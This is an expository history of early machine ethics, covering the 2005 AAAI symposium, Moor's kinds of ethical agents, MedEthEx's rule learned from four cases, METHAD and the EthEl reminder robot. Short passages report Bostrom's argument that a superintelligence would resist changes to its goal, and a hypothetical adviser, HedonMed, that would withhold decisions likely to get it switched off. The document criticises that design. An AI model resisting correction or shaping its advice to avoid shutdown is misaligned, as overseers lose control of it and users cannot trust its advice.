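# Near-term robot applications in the machine ethics of the 2000s

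## Machine ethics in the 2000s and the machines it expected

Machine ethics is a small academic field that took shape around 2005. Its researchers try to make machines behave ethically, while those in computer ethics mostly study how people use and misuse computers. Machine ethicists try to work out what a machine should do when its options differ in how much they help or harm someone, and then build the answer into the machine's program. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the field together and chose practical jobs for their early systems: advising on a patient who refuses treatment, reminding an elderly person to take medicine, holding back an armed robot's fire, and finding past cases for an engineer with an ethical problem.

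Earlier work included Peter Danielson's 1992 book on computer models of moral reasoning. From 2002, Iva Smit, a consultant, also chaired workshops in Baden-Baden, Germany, on ethical decision making in humans and artificial intelligence. Two events in the United States then gave these scattered people a common name and a literature.

### The symposium and the special issue

In autumn 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia. AAAI lists the co-chairs as Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Chris Armen. The proceedings (AAAI 2005) contain nineteen papers and a preface, on subjects from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to the legal status of a nonbiological machine. The Andersons then guest-edited the July/August 2006 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a magazine for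 AI researchers and engineers. Researchr, a bibliographic site, lists eight articles on machine ethics after their introduction, all by people who had contributed to the symposium.

The machines in these papers were mostly modest. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) began with driverless trains, which were already common at airports and had started to appear on metro lines in Paris and Copenhagen. Allen, Wallach and Smit asked whether the software steering a runaway train should take into account that five workers are on one track and a child is on the other, if it has that information. The trains of 2006 could not do this, because nothing in their software represented the ethical side of a choice. The paper also discussed robot couriers in hospitals, robot vacuum cleaners, and the service robots that companies were developing for housework and for helping the elderly. Another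 example involved no robot. Colin Allen had driven from Texas to California and was trying to buy fuel when he found that his credit card company's computer had flagged his account, because he was almost 2,000 miles from home and there was no record of purchases along the way. He fixed the problem with a phone call, but he and his co-authors asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

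Other contributors chose similar subjects. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki wanted household robots to search the web for what most people think of an action before taking it. Bruce McLaren worked on professional engineering ethics. The Andersons and Armen chose medicine, which the Andersons recommended as a starting point because bioethicists work on actual cases and had begun to agree about many of them. Medicine also has a goal that hardly anybody disputes, the patient's health, whereas a business or a lawyer may pursue one that is ethically doubtful.

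### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, supplied the terms that the Andersons and others used to describe their goal. He called a machine an implicit ethical agent if its designers have made it behave acceptably without representing any ethical principle in it. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) gives the example of a cash machine, which must pay out the right amount, checks that the account holds enough money, and often limits daily withdrawals. The machine is honest in a sense because its engineers designed it to be, but its program contains no principle about honesty that it could apply to a case they had not thought of.

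An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and uses them to calculate what to do. An everyday example is EthEl, the Andersons' later robot that reminds patients to take their medicine, which weighs its duties to the patient against each other before it acts. Moor's own example was a robot that distributes aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina. It would track the supplies and the people who need them, and it might have to work out whom to help first. A fixed response like a cash machine's would not be enough for this, because the facts change from case to case and the principles can conflict.

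Moor placed implicit and explicit ethical agents between two other kinds. The weakest kind, "ethical impact agents", includes anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The strongest kind, full ethical agents, have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. He thought that aiming for full agents was too ambitious, at least for the time being, and that stopping at implicit ones was not ambitious enough. He also conceded that the line between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and that explicit ethical robots were still "futuristic".

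The Andersons gave two reasons for building explicit principles into a machine even when a well-designed reflex would produce the right behaviour. A machine that represents its principles can cite them, so people can check its justification as well as its behaviour. It can also draw on those principles in situations its programmers did not foresee. The second reason is weaker, because it holds only if the principles still fit the new situation and the machine can recognise which facts matter there.

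Moor considered a related difficulty "probably the most serious objection to robot ethics". Ethics often depends on common sense, but computers have little of it and "work best in well-defined domains". He answered that a robot without common sense might still do well enough in a limited set of situations, and that people could establish its competence there by examining the justifications it gave. The field's choice of jobs was therefore more than a matter of convenience, since an explicit ethical agent looked feasible only in a bounded setting, with a fixed task, a known list of possible actions and a human in charge.

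### Duties that can give way

An explicit agent needs an ethical theory to calculate with. The easiest to program is act utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net good for everyone it affects. The Andersons and Armen described the procedure in 2005. For each possible action, the program takes each affected person in turn and multiplies the intensity of that person's pleasure or displeasure (say from 2 to −2) by its duration (say in days) and its probability. It then adds up the results:

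total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Suppose a visit has a 50% chance of giving one person strong pleasure for a day and is certain to annoy another person mildly for two days. The pleasure scores 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 and the annoyance scores −1 × 2 × 1 = −2, for a total of −1. If staying at home scores 0, the program recommends staying at home.

The arithmetic is simple once someone has supplied the numbers, but critics object that the theory can justify sacrificing one person for a larger total. It also judges actions only by their future consequences, while what people deserve depends on what they have already done. For these reasons the Andersons preferred the approach of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 described ethics as a set of prima facie duties, which are obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them in the case at hand. Someone who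 has promised to meet a friend for lunch has a duty to turn up. If she passes an injured stranger on the way, her duty to help may be stronger, in which case she can break the promise, even though she was right to think it bound her.

Ross listed seven such duties. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress later proposed four principles for medicine: respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm, promote the patient's welfare, and distribute care and its burdens justly. Neither list includes a procedure for deciding which duty takes priority when they conflict. A doctor can use judgement in such cases, but a programmer has to supply an explicit rule. The Andersons first addressed this problem with MedEthEx, a system that gave advice about patients who refuse treatment. They used a program to learn the missing rule from cases.

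### The robots in the forecasts

In 2007 the Andersons argued that machines capable of hurting people would soon exist. Their evidence came from South Korea, the US Army, and the driverless vehicle contests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

They wrote that South Korea had mustered more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to put "a robot in every home by 2010". The phrase came from Oh Sang Rok, who managed the robot project at the Ministry of Information and Communication. Tom's Hardware, in *South Korea wants to place a robot in every home*, quoted him calling it "my personal goal". The ministry itself expected to reach it between 2015 and 2020. Other reports at the time gave different dates. Econlib (2006) gave 2013 as the ministry's hope, while United Press International's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006) gave 2020.

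The trial that Oh announced in 2006 was to cover 1,000 households and 40 kindergartens. Five types of wheeled robot, priced at $1,000 to $2,000 each, would clean, read to children and identify visitors. By the end of 2010, Korea did not have a robot in every home. A reporter for the South China Morning Post's *I, robot* saw Samsung's first consumer robot, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner, at work in a Seoul showroom.

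Others also took such dates seriously. The Japanese government hoped to see humanoid robots in middle-class homes by 2010, according to MIT Technology Review's *Humanoids for the Home* (2004). Econlib reported that the Japanese Robot Association predicted the personal robot industry would grow from about $5 billion a year to more than $50 billion by 2025. George Bekey, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, led a tour of 25 laboratories in Japan and Korea and told the Taipei Times (2006) that about 90 percent of them were working in some way on robots for the elderly. In 2006 there was good reason to pick eldercare as a field where robots would soon face ethical choices, whether or not the predicted dates proved right.

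Driverless vehicles had already completed DARPA's 132-mile desert course when the Andersons wrote, and in November 2007 a team from Carnegie Mellon University won the urban contest that followed. Moor wrote in 2007 that robotic cars could drive on most roads, across open deserts and through mountain tunnels. Two years later, his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* added city streets to the list.

The Army's example came from Future Combat Systems, a modernisation programme that included plans for armed robotic vehicles to support ground troops with direct-fire and antitank weapons. The Defense Department cancelled the programme in 2009 without fielding those vehicles. Interest in armed robots continued after the cancellation, and Ronald Arkin developed his ethical governor, a software check on lethal action, around the same time.

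These were forecasts of more robots in more places. None of them required a machine that could outthink the people who built it.

### What was already in print

Other writers had been discussing that machine for decades. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote about it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make,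 provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced the idea further back, to a paper Good wrote in 1959, and found that in 1951 Turing already expected machines to take control. The idea was still circulating around the time of the symposium. Virginia Tech reissued Good's 1965 paper as a technical report in March 2005.

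In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at practically everything, including scientific work, wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not meet this definition because it was good at only one thing. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to lead to still more advanced ones, partly because it could build better hardware and improve its own source code.

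The second route is a case of self-modification, in which a machine changes its own program, goals or architecture in ways that go beyond learning within limits its designers set. This includes rewriting its own learning procedure or replacing the goal it was pursuing, but not the learning a spam filter does when it adjusts the weight it gives to certain words.

Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence's top goal could be expected to survive such changes. An agent judges its options by the goals it has now, so if replacing its top goal would make achieving it less likely, the agent has a reason to keep that goal. A superintelligence that starts out friendly can therefore be expected to stay friendly, and one whose only goal is to make paperclips would resist any attempt to change that goal. The argument depends on the machine having a clearly identifiable top goal, and Bostrom allowed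 that humans, with their competing drives, may not have one. He took this as a reason to build a superintelligence with an explicit goal structure.

The founders of machine ethics had ample opportunity to read this work. Bostrom's paper appeared in a volume Smit edited from the Baden-Baden workshops, three years before she co-wrote *Why Machine Ethics?*. Bostrom, Allen and the Andersons all took part in those workshops, though this does not show how closely anyone read Bostrom. Allen and colleagues mentioned a takeover by a superior form of AI among the fears that new technology arouses, denied that advanced robots would enslave or exterminate people, and turned to "the incremental steps arising from present technologies". The symposium's organisers had rejected Bill Hibbard's paper on superintelligent machines but offered him a poster, according to his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI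 Symposium on Machine Ethics*.

The two sides thought about mistakes differently. Moor wrote that people could repair an ethical robot that malfunctioned, so that it would act better in future. This is plainly right for a cash machine or a medicine-reminder robot, but Bostrom's paperclip maker would resist the repair. Moor had no need to consider such a machine, because he was thinking of robots with limited jobs and people who could switch them off. Designing for bounded settings led the field to other assumptions about its machines, which can be seen in who drew up the list of actions, who supplied the facts, and how much of its own program the machine could change.

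## MedEthEx, an adviser on patients who refuse treatment

MedEthEx advises a doctor whose patient, a competent adult, has refused a recommended treatment. The doctor can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind, and MedEthEx gives advice only on that choice. It doesn't diagnose illnesses or suggest treatments, and treating the patient by force is not one of its options.

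The choice can be difficult because competent people sometimes refuse treatment for reasons they would later reject. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) set conditions for calling a decision fully autonomous. The patient must understand her medical situation and what will probably happen without treatment. She must also be free enough of outside constraints, such as pressure from relatives or a lack of money, and of inner ones, such as pain, the effects of medication, or irrational fears that are likely to pass. A doctor who keeps pressing her when her refusal meets these conditions is interfering with a decision that is hers to make, but one who gives up at once when it doesn't may leave her to suffer because, for example, she believed a rumour.

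### JEREMY and the arithmetic of pleasure

The team had first written a simpler program called JEREMY, which shares a first name with Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who described utilitarian reasoning as "moral arithmetic". JEREMY used a rougher version of the utilitarian sum of intensity, duration and probability, leaving out duration and asking only for estimates. The user described an action, named a person it would affect, and chose one of five levels of pleasure and one of three levels of likelihood. The program converted the pleasure to a number from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable) and the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The rest of the calculation was the same, and JEREMY recommended the action with the highest total, or all of them if several tied.

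Anderson and colleagues thought a machine could follow utilitarianism at least as well as a person can, because it does the arithmetic exactly and doesn't favour friends. But they objected to the theory itself. They wanted an ethical theory to be consistent, to give an answer in every dilemma, to be practical, and to agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. Utilitarianism meets the first two requirements, and a program like JEREMY makes it practical, but most ethicists think it gives the wrong answer in some cases.

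Suppose killing one person would save five others. A user enters death as very displeasurable, survival as very pleasurable, and both as very likely. Killing scores 5 × 2 × 0.8 = 8 for the five survivors and −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 for the victim, a total of 6.4. Doing nothing reverses the outcomes and scores −6.4. JEREMY would recommend the killing, and better estimates wouldn't help, because the program is applying the theory correctly.

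Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* argues more broadly that no theory built on a single principle is generally accepted. The team turned instead to Ross's prima facie duties, but these fail the same standards without a way to settle conflicts between them, because a person free to choose which duty is strongest can justify almost anything.

MedEthEx keeps JEREMY's use of numbers, but each number now measures how far an action satisfies or violates one duty. Each one takes into account the intensity of the effect, its duration and how many people it affects.

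### Why the team began with advice and with medicine

The long-term aim was a machine that follows ethical principles itself. In *MedEthEx*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) described their adviser as a first step towards machines that interact with people who need health care. They gave four practical reasons for starting with an adviser, all of them ways in which it requires less work.

An adviser can serve a select group of people in a limited range of situations. MedEthEx serves health workers who face one kind of dilemma, so its designers could list every possible case in advance. They also thought the public would accept an adviser more easily because a person still decides whether to follow its recommendation. This let them postpone the question of whether machines should make moral decisions on their own, which they expected to be more contentious.

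AI programs in general also had trouble getting the data they needed, but an adviser can get them from its user. With MedEthEx, the doctor judges whether a patient is depressed and enters the answer, so the program doesn't have to infer it from the patient's behaviour. Finally, ethicists disagree about some dilemmas, and an adviser can leave those to its user.

MedEthEx probably narrows the problem most by relying on the user to judge whether a patient's refusal is fully autonomous, which may well be the hardest part of the doctor's job.

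The choice of medicine narrowed the problem further. Beauchamp and Childress have four principles, compared with Ross's seven duties, and the team's dilemma involves every principle except justice. Health workers are likely to know how much harm a treatment would prevent, so they can supply the levels the program needs. The agreement among bioethicists is also important, because the program can learn a principle only where experts agree on the answers. One team member had a background in biomedical ethics and could provide expert answers.

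The team also chose medicine because it saw a need there. New research kept raising dilemmas, and many baby boomers were approaching the age when people face end-of-life decisions.

### Eighteen possible cases

MedEthEx describes each action with three numbers, one for each duty.

| Value | Nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) | Beneficence (doing good) | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | The action will probably lead to severe, preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved the patient's life significantly | Not used |
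| −1 | The action will probably lead to some preventable harm | The other action would probably have improved the patient's life somewhat | The worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
| 0 | The action is unlikely to cause or prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve the patient's life | Not used |
| +1 | The action will probably prevent some harm | The action will probably improve the patient's life somewhat | The worker accepts the refusal but doubts that it is fully autonomous |
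| +2 | The action will probably prevent severe harm | The action will probably improve the patient's life significantly | The worker accepts the refusal and believes it is fully autonomous |

The autonomy column has only three values because the dilemma always involves autonomy and never forced treatment. Accepting a refusal scores at least +1 even when the patient is misinformed, so his wishes always carry some weight.

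The MedEthEx interface helps a doctor choose these numbers by asking questions about the patient. The questions for each duty follow a small flowchart (a finite-state automaton), in which each answer leads either to another question or to a final level. The team built the flowcharts from what ethicists told them about this kind of dilemma.

Six numbers could in principle describe a great many cases, but most of them depend on each other here. If trying again might prevent severe harm, then accepting the refusal risks the same severe harm, so a +2 for one action goes with a −2 for the other. Lost benefit works the same way. Let *h* be the level of harm at stake, *b* the level of benefit at stake, and *a* the autonomy score for accepting. In the order harm, benefit, autonomy, every case has this form:

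Try again = (*h*, *b*, −1)

Accept = (−*h*, −*b*, *a*)

The harm at stake is rated 0 (none), 1 (some) or 2 (severe), and the benefit is also rated from 0 to 2. The refusal is either fully autonomous (*a* = 2) or not (*a* = 1). This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases.

### Learning a rule from four patients

The team gave the program four of the 18 cases together with the correct answers.

| Patient | Try again | Accept | Correct action |
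|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an antibiotic for an infection that will probably kill him, because of long-standing religious beliefs | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept |
| Refuses medicine that might relieve some symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept |
| Has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again |
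| Refuses safe, simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, because of what his doctor believes is depression | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again |

The program learns from these cases by inductive logic programming, a machine-learning method that produces logical rules from examples. The rules are Horn clauses, which have the form "if all of these conditions hold, then this conclusion holds". Here the conclusion is supersedes(Action1, Action2), meaning that the first action is ethically preferable to the second.

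The program first subtracts the values of the worse action from those of the better one. For the antibiotic patient, Accept minus Try again is (−2 − 2, −2 − 2, 2 − (−1)), or (−4, −4, 3). The first two values are negative because harm and benefit favour trying again, and the third is positive because autonomy favours accepting. For the cancer patient, Try again minus Accept is (2, 2, −2).

These four differences are positive examples, in which the first action is preferable. The team made four negative examples by swapping the two actions, so in one of them accepting the cancer patient's refusal does not supersede the other action.

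The program starts with the most general rule possible, that every action supersedes every other, which covers both the positive and the negative examples. It then adds and tightens conditions until the rule covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The resulting rule has four clauses, and the first action is preferable if any one of them is true. In each clause, Δ stands for the first action's value minus the second's.

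| Clause | Conditions, all of which must hold | Patient behind it | Other cases it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Δnonmaleficence ≥ −4, Δbeneficence ≥ −4, Δautonomy ≥ 3 | Antibiotic | 8 |
| Low stakes | Δnonmaleficence ≥ −1, Δbeneficence ≥ −3, Δautonomy ≥ −1 | Virus | 1 |
| Harm | Δnonmaleficence ≥ 1, Δbeneficence ≥ −4, Δautonomy ≥ −2 | Cancer | 5 |
| Lost benefit | Δnonmaleficence ≥ −4, Δbeneficence ≥ 3, Δautonomy ≥ −2 | Surgery | 0 |

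No difference can be lower than −4, so a condition of "≥ −4" is always true and the full autonomy clause depends only on autonomy. Anderson and colleagues put the whole set into words as the decision principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

The team rejected a simpler design, which would have given each duty a fixed weight and added up the results, because they didn't know in advance how the duties were related and thought weights could not express the relationship. Their training cases show that they were right, at least on this scale. To choose Accept for the antibiotic patient, the program would need weights for harm and benefit that total less than three-quarters of the weight for autonomy, but to choose Try again for the cancer patient, it would need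 them to total more than the weight for autonomy. No positive weight for autonomy satisfies both conditions.

### Two refusals worked through

To advise on the antibiotic patient, MedEthEx compares the two actions in both orders. Accept minus Try again is (−4, −4, 3). The autonomy difference reaches 3, so the full autonomy clause is true and accepting supersedes trying again. In the other order, the difference is (4, 4, −3), and every clause fails because each requires an autonomy difference of at least −2. The program therefore recommends accepting the refusal, even though the patient will probably die. The team reasons that a competent adult should control what happens to his own body.

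If the same patient refuses the antibiotic because he believes a false rumour about it, and not on religious grounds, the harm and benefit at stake are unchanged. But accepting his refusal now scores 1 for autonomy, so Accept minus Try again becomes (−4, −4, 2). The full autonomy clause fails by one point. The low stakes and harm clauses fail because too much harm is at stake, and the lost benefit clause fails because accepting loses a large benefit. Try again minus Accept is (4, 4, −2), which satisfies the harm clause, so the program recommends trying again.

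The advice changed because the doctor changed one answer about the patient's reasons. Two doctors who disagree about whether a patient's belief is a settled conviction or a passing fear will get opposite advice, and MedEthEx can't determine which of them has judged the patient correctly.

### How much the program had to learn

The correct answers came from the work of the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who published a book on surrogate decision making in 1989, and from the project's ethicist. The team said its ethicist's views reflected a general consensus. MedEthEx's output matched these answers in all 14 cases that were not used to train it.

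Twelve of the 14 follow directly from the training cases, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Anderson and colleagues describe a commonsense inference: if an action is preferable in one case, it is also preferable in any case where every duty favours it at least as much. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, the doctor should also accept one with less serious consequences, which decides the eight other fully autonomous cases. The virus patient's case decides the one where nothing is at stake, and the cancer patient's case decides three where more is at stake.

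In the two remaining cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous, accepting it risks some harm or severe harm, and treatment would bring no further benefit. The program had to generalise to these cases, and it recommended trying again in both because it learns clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. The cancer patient stood to lose some benefit as well as suffer some harm, but the program dropped the benefit condition because it wasn't needed to separate the examples.

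One of these two cases also matters for the team's claim that the learned principle supports Ross's view that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good. They reasoned that any harm justifies another attempt, but a lost benefit does so only if it is large. However, a rule that treats the two duties equally also fits all four training cases. Under that rule, the doctor would accept every fully autonomous refusal, and otherwise try again whenever the levels of harm and benefit at stake add up to at least 2. The two rules disagree only on the case with some harm and no benefit at stake. The ethicists' verdict on that case supports Ross, but the four training cases fit both rules equally well.

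The clauses can also go wrong outside the 18 cases. The numerical scale allows for 729 combinations of differences, and the team called part of the low stakes clause "somewhat speculative", to be corrected if a counterexample turned up. One counterexample is an action that is worse than its alternative on every duty, by 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy. It still satisfies the low stakes clause, so the program would rate it preferable. The program would also rate the alternative preferable, under the harm clause, and so contradict itself. None of the 18 cases has these values, so the fault doesn't affect MedEthEx's advice on its own dilemma, but the clauses need checking before anyone uses them with a wider range of numbers.

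The team therefore showed only that a program can turn a few expert judgements into an explicit rule that people can read, test and dispute, and that the rule can cover every case in a small domain. Anderson and colleagues claimed to have solved Ross's problem "at least in a constrained domain", and planned to try other dilemmas and add the duty of justice. They reported no trial in which doctors used the program.

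### An objection to having several duties

The Andersons later used the same decision principle in EthEl, their medicine-reminder robot. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, the ethicists Lucas and Comstock object to EthEl's ethical theory, and their objection applies equally to MedEthEx. They argue that people have one overriding duty, to satisfice expected welfare, and that machines have the same duties as people. To satisfice is to choose an option that is good enough, but not necessarily the best. A choice meets their minimum standard if it makes some people happier overall without making anyone unhappy.

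They imagine a future adviser called HedonMed. It would start from the same expert judgements as EthEl but treat them as provisional. When it lacked time or information, it would follow rules of thumb, such as respecting what the patient wants. Otherwise it would make a utilitarian calculation and act on the result, even if this violated a duty. The idea comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought people should follow simple moral rules in daily life and reserve such calculation for ideal conditions. HedonMed would usually respect autonomy, since people are happier when they feel in control of their lives, but in rare cases it would override a patient's decision for his own welfare.

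The Andersons had said that a theory with several duties captures the complexity of moral decisions, combines the strengths of rival theories, and adapts well to different fields. Lucas and Comstock accept the point about complexity for now, but think better information could make it false. They think Hare's theory combines the same strengths. They don't see what adapting to a field means, and they deny that allowing exceptions is an advantage in itself, because a theory is supposed to specify which exceptions are justified.

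This reflects a disagreement about intuition. For the Andersons, a theory has to agree with expert intuition, and utilitarianism fails that test when it recommends killing one person to save five. Lucas and Comstock think intuitions are a sensible place to start, but that a machine with enough information might show some of them to be mistaken. If they are right, MedEthEx preserves the opinions of a few ethicists from around 1989 and offers no way to find out whether those opinions were wrong.

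They say that their alternative, HedonMed, would let Paul suffer a small pain if Peter needed the medicine to survive. Most people would agree with that choice, but it makes Paul unhappy, so it seems to fail their minimum standard. They also set aside the question of how far a machine should defer to a patient's religious views, although HedonMed and MedEthEx would be most likely to differ on cases like that of the antibiotic patient. Finally, they wrongly describe the Andersons' method as adding up each action's three values. For the antibiotic patient, adding would give 3 for trying again and −2 for accepting, the opposite of the Andersons' answer.

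HedonMed would also predict how people would react to its decisions. If it predicted that a decision would seem so inhumane that everyone would agree to switch HedonMed off, it would have a decisive reason to withhold that decision. Lucas and Comstock present this as a way to keep the machine in line with its culture. But a doctor using HedonMed couldn't be sure whether it had recommended what was best for the patient or what would keep it running. MedEthEx is much cruder, but its user can check the advice against four clauses.

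The two sides disagree less in practice than in theory. Lucas and Comstock admit that HedonMed needs technology that did not exist when they wrote, and they think it is reasonable to build machines that follow rules of thumb until it does. Their objection is a good reason to keep MedEthEx's principle open to revision, but it gives a designer little reason to build the system differently.

### METHAD

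Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, knew of only one earlier attempt to build an adviser for clinical ethics, MedEthEx, which they said had never got beyond an early prototype. They pointed out that its dilemma is less controversial than many others, since the law already gives competent patients the right to refuse treatment. Their own adviser, METHAD, recommends whether a medical intervention should go ahead. It was meant to cover many kinds of case, including abortion, consent in children, requests for futile treatment, and the withdrawal of life support.

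METHAD takes 20 inputs. The user enters how much the treatment could change the patient's life expectancy and quality of life, for better or worse, and how likely each change is. A slider records whether the patient would rather have a longer life or a better one. Other questions cover the patient's age, written instructions and ability to make decisions, and how well a relative or other representative knows the patient's wishes. Like MedEthEx, METHAD leaves out justice, because countries and philosophers disagree too much about how to distribute medical resources fairly.

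The team instead used a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 nodes and 54 connections in which every node stands for something a person can name, such as the patient's ability to decide or the principle of autonomy. They thought logical rules, which work with true and false, would be too rigid, and they expected to need a long list of convoluted rules to cover the many interacting factors in a real case. A deep neural network would have needed far more cases than they had, and people can't easily see why it gives a particular answer.

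Each connection has a positive or negative weight. At every step, a node adds up the weighted values of the nodes that feed into it, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and passes it on. The process repeats until the values settle. The value of a final node is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour).

Meier and colleagues set the weights with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose answers come closest to the given solutions, combines them to make new sets, and occasionally introduces a random change. The solutions were for 69 cases from published casebooks. Where a book didn't recommend an answer, the team's ethicists supplied the one they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach. The team also added copies of cases with a single detail changed, to help the program learn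 which facts mattered.

To test METHAD on cases it had not seen, they trained it on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. They did this for three different splits, with ten models for each. When they counted any score of 0.5 or more as approval, METHAD agreed with the textbooks and ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases.

Agreement on test cases varied widely by subject. It was 92% for patients' refusals of treatment and 83% for withholding or withdrawing treatment, but only 60% for futile treatment. It was 27% for mental health, though the whole collection had only three such cases. With so few examples, these figures are a better guide to where METHAD struggled than to how it would perform in a hospital. They also measure agreement with particular ethicists, and Meier and colleagues wrote that even ethics committees' decisions are not objectively correct.

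At first, METHAD did particularly badly on the dilemma that MedEthEx was built for. When competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who reject blood transfusions, its scores in favour of treatment were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. Many of its training cases combined a large gain in life expectancy and few side effects with a recommendation to treat, and the program had not learned that a patient's autonomy can outweigh these benefits. The team reduced the error by adding more case variations in which autonomy decided the answer.

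MedEthEx gets this kind of case right because a single clause makes full autonomy decisive whatever else is at stake. METHAD has to reach the same result by balancing weights, and can get it wrong if the examples are unbalanced. A mistake by METHAD would also matter more, because it could recommend treating a competent patient against his will, whereas if MedEthEx wrongly recommends trying again, the patient has to have another conversation.

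METHAD's designers did not intend anyone to use it without supervision. The program was still a feasibility study in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (Meier and Hein, 2023). Meier and Hein expected such advisers to support human judgement for the foreseeable future, for example by helping to train medical students or by giving patients and relatives informal guidance on cases too minor or uncontroversial for an ethics committee.

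## EthEl, a robot that reminds patients to take medicine

EthEl, the Andersons' robot, reminds patients to take their medicine and notifies an overseer, usually a doctor, when a patient's refusal becomes serious. *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008) introduced the prototype at a symposium on AI in eldercare. The robot uses the same decision principle as MedEthEx, but it sends its reminders and messages without anyone approving them first.

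### Reminder systems before EthEl

Engineers had already built a robot that gave reminders. *Autominder*, by Pollack, Brown and colleagues, described software that reminded older people with mild to moderate memory impairment to eat, drink, use the toilet and take their medicine, so that they could stay in their own homes longer. The software ran on Pearl, a mobile robot built at Carnegie Mellon University for the Nursebot project. Most reminder devices on the market sounded alarms at fixed times, but Autominder could move or cancel a reminder to suit what the person was doing.

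A caregiver first drew up a daily plan in consultation with the person. The software stored the plan as limits on the number of minutes between events. For example, the rule that she should take her medicine within an hour of finishing breakfast became:

0 ≤ (start of taking medicine) − (end of breakfast) ≤ 60

If her medicine was due between 14:00 and 15:00 and she then arranged to play bridge elsewhere at 14:30, Autominder would work out that she had to take it before she left. The program also estimated what she had already done, but it had little evidence because Pearl's sensors detected only which room she was in. If she spent a few minutes in the bathroom at 10:40, Autominder could infer that she had used the toilet, cancel the 11:00 reminder and plan another for about 13:40. If her favourite television programme started at 13:30, it could instead remind her at 13:25 and explain that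 this would avoid an interruption.

Pollack and colleagues wanted Autominder's reminders to keep the person aware of her plans and satisfy both her and her caregiver, without making her day less efficient or her too reliant on the system. Concern for her independence is an ethical aim, but they treated it as one feature of a good schedule. None of these aims covers a person who hears the reminder and refuses, which is the situation the Andersons chose for EthEl.

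People who built such systems had met machine ethicists at the AAAI symposia in 2005. The eldercare and machine ethics symposia shared a session where the Andersons presented MedEthEx. Later that day, Susan Anderson moderated a panel on the ethics of eldercare technology.

### How EthEl decides when to remind and when to notify

The Andersons explained the robot's inputs in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. The overseer enters five things about each medicine:

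- the time when the patient should take it
- the greatest harm that could result from not taking it
- how long that harm would take to occur
- the greatest benefit the patient could expect from it
- how long it would take for the patient to lose that benefit

All of these entries except the time are medical estimates. EthEl uses the entries to calculate how far each of its options satisfies or violates MedEthEx's three duties, and these levels change over time. A dose that is ten minutes late usually matters little, so respect for autonomy favours leaving the patient alone, but a longer delay can risk more harm or a greater loss of benefit. EthEl reminds the patient when the principle ranks reminding above not reminding, and it notifies the overseer when the patient could suffer harm or lose a considerable benefit.

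Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a numerical version of the rule for notifying. It scores each action from −1 to 1 on preventing harm, from −2 to 2 on benefit, and from −1 to 1 on autonomy. The clauses work as they do in MedEthEx, with Δ here standing for the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying:

| Clause | Conditions |
|---|---|
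| Harm | Δharm prevention ≥ 1 |
| Lost benefit | Δbenefit ≥ 3 |
| Low stakes | Δharm prevention ≥ −1, Δbenefit ≥ −3, Δautonomy ≥ −1 |

In one example, a patient refuses a medicine and will suffer some harm without it. Notifying the overseer scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 and 1. Notifying therefore scores 2 higher on preventing harm and 2 lower on autonomy. This satisfies the harm clause, so the robot notifies the overseer.

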